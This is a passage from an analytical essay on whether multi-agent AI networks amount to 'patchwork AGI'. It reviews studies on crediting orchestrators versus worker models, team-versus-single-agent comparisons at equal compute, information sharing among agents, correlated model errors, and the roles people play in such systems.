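*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) puts a simpler version into practice. The full calculation would cost too much, so the training method masks one worker at a time and checks whether the team still gets the right answer. The planner affects the answer only indirectly, through the subtasks it sets, and the paper defines its credit from that of the workers:

planner's credit = λ × the average of max(worker's credit, 0),

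where λ is a constant that the developers choose. Teams trained this way did about 14% better on average than earlier multi-agent methods across four benchmarks. For the dispute about orchestrators, however, the formula assumes what an assessor would want to measure. A planner's share here depends on λ, and no experiment removes the planner to see what it was worth.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify two further problems with rerunning a team without some of its members. The number of runs grows quickly, from seven possible teams with three agents to 1,023 with ten. Rerunning is also unstable, because removing an early message changes everything that later agents read. They instead trace each scored element of the answer from one completed run back through the messages that supported it. In a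 medical question-answering system with three agents, this needed 85.7% fewer model calls than running every team and ranked the agents' contributions similarly (a correlation of 0.81).

Tracing content measures workers' contributions better than orchestrators'. A revenue figure in B's report would be traced to C's table, but the decision to use C instead of a worse parser might leave no trace in the text. A coordinator like the one in TRINITY, which contributes no text, would apparently get no credit for choosing well. Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little content but whose disruption did a lot of damage.

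How often the orchestrator calls each worker is easy to count but a poor guide to how much that worker matters. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator to direct ten models. They compared how much work it sent to each model with how strongly its routing decisions depended on what that model had written. The two measures agreed on school mathematics but matched poorly on a test of many academic subjects, where some frequently chosen models had little influence. Masking the most influential model disrupted the pattern of handoffs more than masking a frequently chosen one. However, the study measured influence on routing, which may differ from influence on whether the final answer is right.

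### What an orchestrator can do alone

Two experiments with orchestrators of the same size, 8 billion parameters, give nearly opposite answers to the solo test.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built teams from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. An orchestrator directed three workers, which searched the web, wrote and ran code, and read files. The workers could communicate only with the orchestrator. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that often require web searches or attached files, an 8B orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0% with its team. The same model using the tools directly scored 21.8%, a difference of two of the 165 questions tested. A single 32B model using the tools directly matched the team's 23.0%.

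Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, started from the same 8B model but gave it much stronger workers, including GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for good results, in this case correct answers, low cost, speed and use of the tools the user preferred. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the trained orchestrator scored 37.1%. GPT-5 with a search engine and code tools scored 35.1%, at about three times the cost. The original 8B model, with those basic tools and no workers, scored only 4.7%. Training might have raised its solo score somewhat, but hardly to near 37%.

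By the solo test, the orchestrator therefore accounts for about 95% of the team's score in one experiment and about 13% in the other. A rough Shapley calculation for Su and colleagues' system assigns about 3 points to the orchestrator and about 34 to the workers. It uses a score of 4.7 for the orchestrator alone and GPT-5's score of 35.1 for the workers alone.

Those figures depend on treating GPT-5 as a worker. Su and colleagues call it an "intelligent tool", and their orchestrator reaches it through the same interface as the search engine. If GPT-5 is a tool, "the orchestrator alone with the same tools" means the entire system, and the orchestrator's solo score is 37.1%. This problem is easy to miss in the analogy with a calculator, because nobody would expect a calculator to do the accounts by itself. A reasonable rule is to count something as a worker if it would score well on the whole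 task by itself. By that rule, GPT-5 is clearly a worker and a search engine is not.

Żywot and colleagues also ran their 8B model on GAIA with and without reasoning, and with and without its team, which allows an exact Shapley calculation.

| Orchestrator | No workers or tools | With workers and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| With reasoning | 8.5% | 23.0% |

Reasoning and workers together add 18.2 points to the plain model's score, with 7.0 coming from reasoning and 11.2 from the workers and their tools. The orchestrator's ability to reason was clearly important, but by this calculation, having a team with tools contributed more.

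Some of the gain may come from the scaffold rather than from the orchestrator or its workers. On competition mathematics, the reasoning orchestrator stopped calling its workers, yet it scored 55.0% inside the scaffold and 36.7% as a bare model. When Żywot and colleagues removed the scaffold's structured memory, which keeps a short record of the plan and the results so far, the score fell back to 36.7%. Graduate-level science showed a similar pattern, with 58.6% in the full system, 50.5% without the memory and 50.0% for the bare model. The mathematics test had only 60 problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a sceptic who credits such gains to the orchestrator is probably mistaking the scaffold's contribution for the model's. In the running example, the scaffold comes from B, not A.

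### Putting a different model in charge

Su and colleagues carried out the most informative swaps. They gave seven models the same tasks from Humanity's Last Exam under three conditions. In the first column of scores below, each model used only search, code and similar basic tools. In the second, it directed a pool of workers that included GPT-5. In the third, it directed a different pool without GPT-5, whose strongest members included Claude Opus 4.1.

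| Model in charge | Basic tools only | Workers including GPT-5 | Workers without GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7% | 30.6% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8% | 25.8% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0% | 32.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| The trained 8B orchestrator | Not given | 37.1% | 22.0% |

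GPT-5 was the best solver but one of the worst at directing other models. It scored 35.1% by itself but 21.2% when it could delegate, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker model. In Shapley terms, the workers' contribution after GPT-5 joined was negative. The untrained 8B model did much better as the orchestrator, mainly because it handed so much to GPT-5. Nobody had trained these 2025 models for this job, and newer ones may delegate more sensibly. But the results show that skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at directing others, which weakens the assumption that a frontier orchestrator must be the source of a network's ability.

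The middle column also shows that giving the untrained 8B model access to strong workers raised its score by 25.9 points. Training it to direct them added another 6.5 points.

An orchestrator contributes partly through the instructions it writes. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7B model to write a plan for each problem. The plan lists subtasks in ordinary language, names a worker for each one and specifies which earlier answers that worker may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it. With workers that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the Conductor beat every worker on all seven benchmarks, averaging 77.3% against 74.8% for GPT-5.

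Nielsen and colleagues then trained a 3B version in the same way. The two versions chose the same workers about equally often, but the 7B version scored higher on programming problems, which they attribute to better instructions. Unlike a receptionist, who only needs to know which doctor to call, the Conductor also has to understand enough of the problem to divide it sensibly. For the bank's report, the orchestrator might tell D's agent to count leases as debt before computing any ratios. An orchestrator that does so deserves some credit for the analysis, even if D does all the arithmetic.

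TRINITY shows how far a system's score can fall when a weak coordinator does its job badly. The coordinator is a small model that reads the conversation so far, picks one of seven models and assigns it to plan, carry out a step or check the work. Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly makes small random changes and favours those that work best. The system scored 61.5% on a set of programming problems with strict limits on output length. When a standard reinforcement learning method was used instead, the coordinator chose almost at random, and the system scored 25.3% with the same seven models. GPT-5 in every role scored 59.5%.

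On that test, a well-trained coordinator scored two points more than the best worker alone, while a badly trained one lost more than half of what was available. The coordinator therefore looks more important when the assessor compares it with a badly trained one than with the best worker. But bad coordination can waste the workers' ability, so the larger difference doesn't show that a good coordinator supplies that ability.

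### Replacing the workers

Żywot and colleagues varied the size of the workers under an 8B orchestrator and again measured the score on GAIA.

| Size of each worker | Orchestrator with reasoning | Orchestrator without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 23.0% | 7.9% |
| 8B | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| 32B | 23.6% | 13.3% |

With reasoning, workers nearly nineteen times larger got one more question right. Without reasoning, larger workers helped more, presumably because they could make up for vague instructions. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such systems more than the workers do. This is good evidence for the sceptic's view.

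The workers still mattered. Without the web searcher, the score fell from 23.0% to 13.3%, and without the file reader it fell to 16.4%. The system needed a worker that could search the web, but a very small model was enough. Changing only the size of the worker model cannot reveal the need for web search, because every version uses the same search engine.

The result also does not show that a bigger orchestrator is better. When every part used reasoning and the workers had 8B parameters, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and the 32B one scored 21.2%. The benefit came from letting the orchestrator reason before acting. The experiment covers only one model family and one simple arrangement of workers. Its five test sets each contain 60 to 200 questions, and even the best teams failed three quarters of the GAIA questions. Stronger workers might matter more on tasks where each step is hard.

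The worker models mattered a great deal in Su and colleagues' experiment. The trained orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with a pool that included GPT-5, but 22.0% after switching to one that did not. In both cases it scored about two points higher than a leading worker did alone (35.1% for GPT-5 and 19.8% for Claude Opus 4.1). This is consistent with the workers supplying most of the knowledge and the orchestrator adding a little by using them well. Part of the drop may have occurred because the orchestrator had never worked with the new models in training and had to rely on written descriptions of them.

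The effect varied greatly between tasks. On FRAMES, a test of factual questions that require several sources, the same change of workers lowered the trained orchestrator's score only from 76.3% to 73.8%. The search tools stayed the same, and they may have mattered most. On τ²-Bench, which tests whether an agent can use software functions correctly while dealing with a user, the score fell from 80.2% to 48.8%. A single figure for the orchestrator's share would hide these differences. To support a claim about generality, an assessor should calculate the share for each domain, because an orchestrator could account for most of the ability in research and very little in mathematics.

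Training can make an orchestrator less dependent on particular workers. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor further with a random selection of workers for each question. When restricted to open models, which it had rarely used before, it still beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. Getting good work from whichever workers are available is a more general skill than having learned that one particular model is good at programming, and an assessor has more reason to credit it to the orchestrator.

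### How Sakana AI describes Fugu

Sakana AI's researchers developed TRINITY and the Conductor before the company released Fugu. *Sakana Fugu*, the June 2026 launch announcement, presents the orchestrator as the lasting part of the system and describes the models it directs as "entirely swappable agents". If a provider withdraws a model, Fugu is supposed to send the work to another. The company had a commercial reason to stress this, since US export controls had just cut off access to two of Anthropic's models.

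The calculator analogy applies again when workers are swappable. If Fugu can replace any model in its pool without much loss, no single model deserves much credit, as with the two parsers above. But the pool as a whole could still be indispensable. Fugu's faster version only selects a model, so it would score nothing if every provider withdrew at once. Sakana AI also promises that Fugu will improve as better models join the pool, which would make little sense if the orchestrator supplied most of the ability.

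The best evidence for Fugu's own contribution is a comparison with models it cannot call. Sakana AI reports that Fugu Ultra, the slower version that coordinates several models on one request, performs about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. If the scores can be compared fairly, good orchestration made up for not having the strongest models. However, the rival models' developers reported those models' scores and may have used different scaffolds. The comparison also cannot show how much of the gain comes from Fugu's choices and how much from letting several models work on the same problem.

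Fugu's training also makes its skill partly dependent on the workers. According to the technical report, Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on each training question and taught the faster version to prefer those with the highest average success. It then refined these preferences on complete programming jobs, where some models that reason well are unreliable at editing files or reacting to errors. Much of what Fugu has learned is therefore knowledge about particular models. The system can ignore an excluded model's score, but a new model needs its own score, which presumably requires more data or training.

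### When one model fills every role

The dispute changes if the orchestrator and the workers are copies of the same model. In *ODSA* (2026), the orchestrator remembers the whole investigation, decides what to try next and eventually accepts a solution, but it never attempts the problem. The workers, which are fresh copies of the model, write every solution. The sceptic is still right that a single model supplies all the ability that comes from models. Counting the orchestrator and workers separately would only divide the credit among copies of that model.

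How copies of a model are organised can still make a large difference. In *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model managed others on 100 recent, hard programming problems. The manager wrote a plan and assigned one task at a time, and the workers kept their notes and code in shared files. The copies had no training for these roles.

| Model | Single call | With manager and workers |
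|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% |

The extra 25.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B came from the arrangement, and so partly from the people who designed it, since no other model could have supplied them. The manager split up problems, and the shared files preserved useful ideas from one call to the next. The system also ran the programs on sample tests where it could, and if a test failed, it kept going even when the manager had chosen to stop. It produced about three times as much output on average, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. The single-call version of Qwen3.8-27B sometimes ran out of space before producing any code, once after repeating the same phrase 7,743 times.

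With an earlier version of the scaffold, some models gained nothing or got worse. Gao and colleagues also never had one model direct another. Their experiment includes models from the second half of 2026, whereas the swap tests by Żywot and colleagues and Su and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. It is still unknown how much a late-2026 frontier model would gain from directing other companies' models, or how much performance would drop with a weaker model in its place. The same kind of swap test could measure both.

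### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference between the studies is how much the workers could do. In Żywot and colleagues' teams, the workers were models just capable enough for simple jobs such as searching and reading files, which made them more like calculators. The orchestrator did the hard part, which was deciding what to look for. Su and colleagues gave their orchestrator a worker that could answer many of the questions outright, so their system was more like a team of specialists, although both studies called the workers agents or tools. C's parser is closer to the calculator. A tax lawyer's agent that B's orchestrator found on the open network would be closer to the specialists.

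The effect of swapping orchestrators also depends on how they were trained. Żywot and colleagues used models as their developers had released them, so the large improvement from switching on reasoning was in a planner that had not been trained for the role. Su and colleagues and the Sakana AI researchers trained their orchestrators specifically to use stronger models, which makes a small coordinator valuable without making it good at the tasks. An untrained frontier model might also manage better after similar training, so the GPT-5 result should not be generalized to all frontier orchestrators.

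How much credit the orchestrator deserves can depend on how hard each part is to replace. B could switch from C to another parser fairly easily, but if only A's model could plan the report, the orchestrator would deserve most of the credit. It would deserve less in a network built around the only agent with access to a hospital's records, because several models could direct that network but none could replace that agent. An assessor can check this by trying realistic substitutes that B could buy, instead of simply removing each part.

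The sceptic is probably right about B's present service, because A's model does most of the tasks alone and C fills one gap. The same argument fails when a cheap model directs stronger specialists, and companies have a financial reason to build such networks. Su and colleagues' orchestrator is small, and the model they made it from answered fewer than one in twenty questions on Humanity's Last Exam with basic tools. A regulator who tested only the directing model would probably let the system through, although the whole system scored higher than GPT-5.

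## Can a network do more than its strongest member?

Su and colleagues' orchestrated system beat GPT-5 by two points on Humanity's Last Exam, but GPT-5 was also the strongest model in the system. An assessor who had tested only GPT-5 would have come close to the system's score. If most networks are like this, assessors can judge what a network can do by testing its strongest model, without drawing the boundary around the whole network.

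A fair test has to give the network and the single model the same amount of computation. Five agents that exchange messages for three rounds make about fifteen model calls. A single model also does better with fifteen calls, since it can reason for longer or answer fifteen times and take the most common answer. If a network beats one quick answer from a single model, the extra computation may be the only reason.

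### Comparisons at equal effort

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. They tested models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5) on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, in which each question requires several facts. The single agent used the whole budget in one pass, while five team designs divided it among their members. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both sets of questions.

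| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Workers on parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent's average score was either the best or statistically tied with the best. Some individual results were exceptions. For example, with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on MuSiQue as a debating team and 41.9% alone, though prompting the single agent to think longer raised its score to 45.5%.

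Teams solved some questions that the single agent missed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the workers in sequence got 72 such questions right, but they missed 124 that the single agent solved. They considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates per question as the single agent did, which led them away from the answer more often than to it.

Tran and Kiela also offer a proof. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that team members derive from *C* and pass on. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that

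*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages cannot reveal more about the answer than the material behind them. Whatever a team can work out from *M*, a single agent could work out by first writing the same messages to itself. The proof assumes that the single agent has all the material and makes perfect use of it. Either condition can fail.

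Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tested agents on actions instead of questions. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, and one 7B model with fixed weights. They ran one automatic search to improve the instructions for a lone agent and another for a team of planner, executor and critic, with roughly the same number of model calls for each search. The team then completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the lone agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 80% of the time.

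The team had the advantage of more calls per task, 32.2 against 18.0 for the lone agent. The planner's advice changed the executor's next action only 14% of the time, and the search never found instructions that made the planner or critic more useful. But 134 tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit, and Dylan and colleagues accept that larger models, or a different model in each role, might gain more from working as a team.

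Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, pooled nine published studies. In 474 comparisons where the single model also had several attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and failed to beat the single model in 74% of cases. One of the nine studies shows how comparing a team with a single answer can overstate the benefit of teamwork. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the same five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lost part of the gain from the extra attempts.

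The pooled average does not show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits. One of the nine is Tran and Kiela's, so the average is not independent of the results above. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment suggests why debate can do harm. Five copies of an 8B model all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

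### When splitting the work pays

Real models use their input imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. When they replaced 70%, the workers running in sequence clearly did better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the workers ahead.

A long job can overload an agent even if nobody corrupts the text, because the agent's earlier work fills its context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) treats the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off between two losses of accuracy. The attention tax is what an agent loses as its context fills up, and the handoff tax is what a fresh agent loses by starting from a summary instead of the full record.

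If ε(*c*) is the chance of failing a step with *c* tokens of context, Anchan and Sen measure the loss as *g*(*c*) = −log(1 − ε(*c*)), which lets them add up losses over many steps. Let *a*ₜ be the extra loss a single agent suffers at step *t* compared with a fresh agent, and *h* the loss at each handoff. If a new agent takes over at every step, splitting a job of *L* steps pays when

*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1)*h*.

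If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, every *a*ₜ is zero and the single agent never does worse, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion. If accuracy falls steadily, splitting the work does better beyond some length. That length is 22 transactions with Anchan and Sen's illustrative figures for checking a ledger.

They then ran a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Some transactions reversed or released earlier amounts identified only by number, so the agent had to remember those amounts or find them in its notes. In one arrangement, a single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a short note for the next agent. The table gives the share of 100 ledgers for which each arrangement got the final balance exactly right.

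| Transactions | One agent | Chain of fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent failed 2.7% of steps when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71% when it held more than 36,000. Both arrangements had the same allowance per step, not counting the notes. Anchan and Sen had predicted from separate measurements that the chain would outperform the single agent at all three lengths. They also predicted that its advantage would begin at about ten transactions, but did not test ledgers that short.

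Every agent in the winning chain was a copy of the same model. Anchan and Sen argue that a single agent that cleared its context and kept a note would get the same benefit, so the gain comes from managing context, not from having more members. They also cite an audit in which an expert divided a long financial task among GPT-5 agents and raised the score from 57.0 to 96.5. A similar division barely helped the older GPT-4o (22.1 to 22.6), probably because it failed too many of the individual steps.

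Teams can also gain when a task splits into independent parts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of model, team design and task, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did up to 80.8% better than a single agent, in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every team design did 39% to 70% worse. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, though the statistical model behind this finding explains only 37% of the variation in results.

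B's financial report involves both parallel and sequential work. Separate agents could calculate the ratios for different years at the same time, but the orchestrator cannot draft the conclusions until it has those ratios. An assessor could capture most of these gains by testing A's model with a generous budget inside a scaffold that splits the work and clears the context. The system boundary would then need to include the model and its scaffold, but not other companies' agents.

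### What only one member can reach

Tran and Kiela's proof also requires the single agent to have all the material. It usually did in the experiments above, because the members of each team shared the same tools and permissions. Members of an open network would often have different ones. A hospital's agent can read patient records, a bank's agent can move money, and a laboratory's agent can operate its robots. A's model cannot read a record that the hospital refuses to show it, however capable the model is.

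Pooling evidence is one of three ways Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says communication can raise accuracy. The others are an outside check, such as running a program to see whether it works, and having members whose errors differ. Pooling can matter even when no member's evidence is useful alone. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. An agent learns nothing about the answer from one or two of the tosses, but can work it out from all three.

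*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) draws a related distinction between reviewers that add computation and reviewers that add information. A critic reading the same records as the planner may notice that a schedule exceeds a factory's capacity, but the planner could have done that extra computation itself. The critic adds new information when it opens a record that the planner never had.

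*Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (2025) describes a working example with a clinic, an insurer and a network of specialists. Each organisation keeps exclusive control of its data, tools and passwords. Its agent sends the others only short summaries and coded tokens that link a patient's records without revealing the patient's identity.

A network can fail to use the information it needs even when its agents hold it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes HiddenBench, a test in which each agent knows something the others do not. In one task, a group must choose where to take shelter. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge only by combining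 these two facts.

Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 8% to 22% of the time before discussion. Teams averaged 30.1% after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The teams outperformed their individual members but used only a small part of what those members collectively knew. They tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured. Larger teams did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion added about 35 percentage points for teams of three agents but less than one for teams of seven.

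The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to disclose everything at the start. They scored 80.0% under a milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason against the leading option. The clinic and the insurer could adopt the milder rule more easily, since their arrangement exists to prevent full disclosure.

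Agents also make mistakes when they know exactly what to share. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one slice of a dataset and asked the team for a result that depended on all of it, such as the largest number or a sorted list. The best of three open models succeeded 36.9% of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two performed 15% to 49% worse than one agent that had all the data. The agents often collected the right information and then combined it wrongly. A run counted as successful only if every agent gave the right answer, which is stricter than B's service requires, since only the orchestrator has to deliver the report. But the difficulty persists in newer work, and *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) argues that agents must learn to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others.

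Exclusive access lets a network do things that its strongest member cannot, but it is less clear whether this counts towards general intelligence. If A's model could do the whole task once the hospital gave it the records, then the network supplied permission, not skill. Levels of AGI judges systems by their potential, so legal and social obstacles don't count against them, and an assessor should give the model the records and test it alone. But a regulator who wants to know what could happen next month would care that only the network can already act on those records.

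### Many agents, few models

Tomašev and colleagues list differences in training as one reason agents complement one another. Those differences may be smaller than you would expect from the number of suppliers, because nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the same three model families. C's parser and D's agent could both run on the same model as B's orchestrator without B knowing.

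Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent agents they are worth is

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

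Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how far the models share weaknesses, because the study calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

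Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are better evidence of a network's diversity, because two models can be wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or architecture. More accurate models also agree more in their errors. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that two strong models from rival companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers may therefore overstate a network's diversity. This problem may grow as models improve.

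Still, luck explained little of the gap that Lu and colleagues found between routers and the oracle, so some models can answer questions that others cannot.

In terms of skill, a hundred agents built on one model are close to one system. If the model reasons badly about leases, C, D and the orchestrator probably all do, and asking one to check another gives little protection. But a shared model doesn't give agents a shared memory, shared aims or a single place to send a task. Two copies that work for rival banks are separate agents by almost any of the criteria for unity, and they hold different passwords. An assessor should record both the base models in a network and the separate sets of permissions. The number of different models is a better guide to the range of skills, while the permissions determine what the network can reach.

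### Human groups and their cleverest members

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, called *c*, explained more than 40% of the variation in scores. *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns speaking.

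Bates and Gupta (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Smart Groups of Smart People*. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) also questioned whether the original data supported a general factor. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that includes Woolley, replied in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The dispute is not fully settled, since the main defence comes partly from the factor's original proponents.

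Even if *c* is real, it only describes why some groups do better than others. Every group could still score below its cleverest member, so the factor offers less support for patchwork AGI than its name suggests.

The AI results partly fit both sides of the dispute. When Tran and Kiela tried successive versions of Gemini, stronger models generally improved both single agents and teams, as Bates and Gupta would expect. But when information was scattered among agents, Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its own reasoning accuracy reliably predicted how well a team of its copies would do. A team's working methods seem to matter most when its members hold different information. People were somewhat better at pooling such information than GPT-4.1. On three HiddenBench tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals who had all the facts.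 GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% when a single agent had all the facts. However, a designer can give AI agents a better method by changing their instructions, which is much harder to do with people.

### Are the members still below AGI?

The assumption that no member of a patchwork is general on its own was reasonable when Tomašev and colleagues published their hypothesis in December 2025, but it is much less secure a year later.

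METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. This length is the model's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. Newer models have also improved quickly at unfamiliar tasks. With the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, compared with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

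Neither result is much evidence about breadth, since METR's tasks largely involve software and ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles. Whether a late-2026 frontier model is general still depends on the definition. With its tools, it may well match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, which would make it "competent" on the Levels of AGI grid, though no such model has an official rating. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is harder to satisfy, because newer models that rely on compressed histories and notes might still fail its test of long-term memory storage.

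If a network's strongest member already counts as an AGI, the network is not a patchwork AGI, however much the other members add. Better models also weaken one of the reasons for building teams. Anchan and Sen predict that as models cope better with long contexts, jobs will have to be longer before splitting them helps. The premise still holds for networks built entirely from small, cheap models, such as the Qwen3 teams that Żywot and colleagues tested. Exclusive access remains valuable however capable models become, because even an AGI would need the hospital's agent or permission for a task that depends on the hospital's records.

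## Do the people in the network count?

B's service passes the fifth kind of task, confirming facts by phone, only because it hires a person to make the calls. The service also involves engineers who designed the scaffold, an analyst who set the goal, and somebody who checks the draft and repairs its errors. Each of these roles affects a claim of generality differently.

| Role | In the running example | If the person is inside the boundary | If the person is outside |
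|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | B's engineers | The system can gain any skill the engineers can program | Their finished code still counts, so tasks they planned for flatter the system |
| User | The bank's analyst | The system includes a professional who could do much of the job alone | Any guidance after the first request is unrecorded help |
| Hired worker | The person from E, when making a phone call | Breadth rises by a whole kind of task | The system fails that kind of task |
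| Checker | The same person, when reviewing a draft | Depth changes on every task the person reviews | The score reflects the AI's uncorrected work |

Assessors normally leave a system's designers outside the boundary, as they would the author of a chess program. If B's engineers counted as part of B, it could meet a request for Brazilian tax advice by having them write new software next month, and the assessor would be judging the company instead of its product.

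The user is harder to exclude from the system, because every request contains some guidance. An analyst who asks only for a report on a company leaves the planning to the orchestrator, but one who sends three pages listing the ratios to compute and the filings to distrust has done some of that planning. An analyst who orders five drafts and keeps the best one also contributes judgement, even without writing any of the report.

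Human professionals depend on other people too. The bank's own analyst might phone the company and ask a colleague to read the draft. If an assessor forbids B's orchestrator to hire help, the professional it is compared with should also work without help.

### The "weaker sense" of patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues accept that human participation arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, since a collective that includes a capable person can do whatever that person can do. They reply that this depends on how much the people do and decide. They would still call a collective a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it is otherwise capable enough, it alone sets the objectives and coordinates the effort, and it buys only narrow specialist work or work that requires a physical presence from people.

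Whether B's human checker disqualifies the team depends on what the checker does. Suppose the checker compares the draft with the filings, sees that C's parser lost a minus sign, and corrects the figure. The orchestrator decides that the draft needs checking, chooses what to send, and puts the correction into the report. The checker does only one narrow piece of work, so B's team isn't disqualified.

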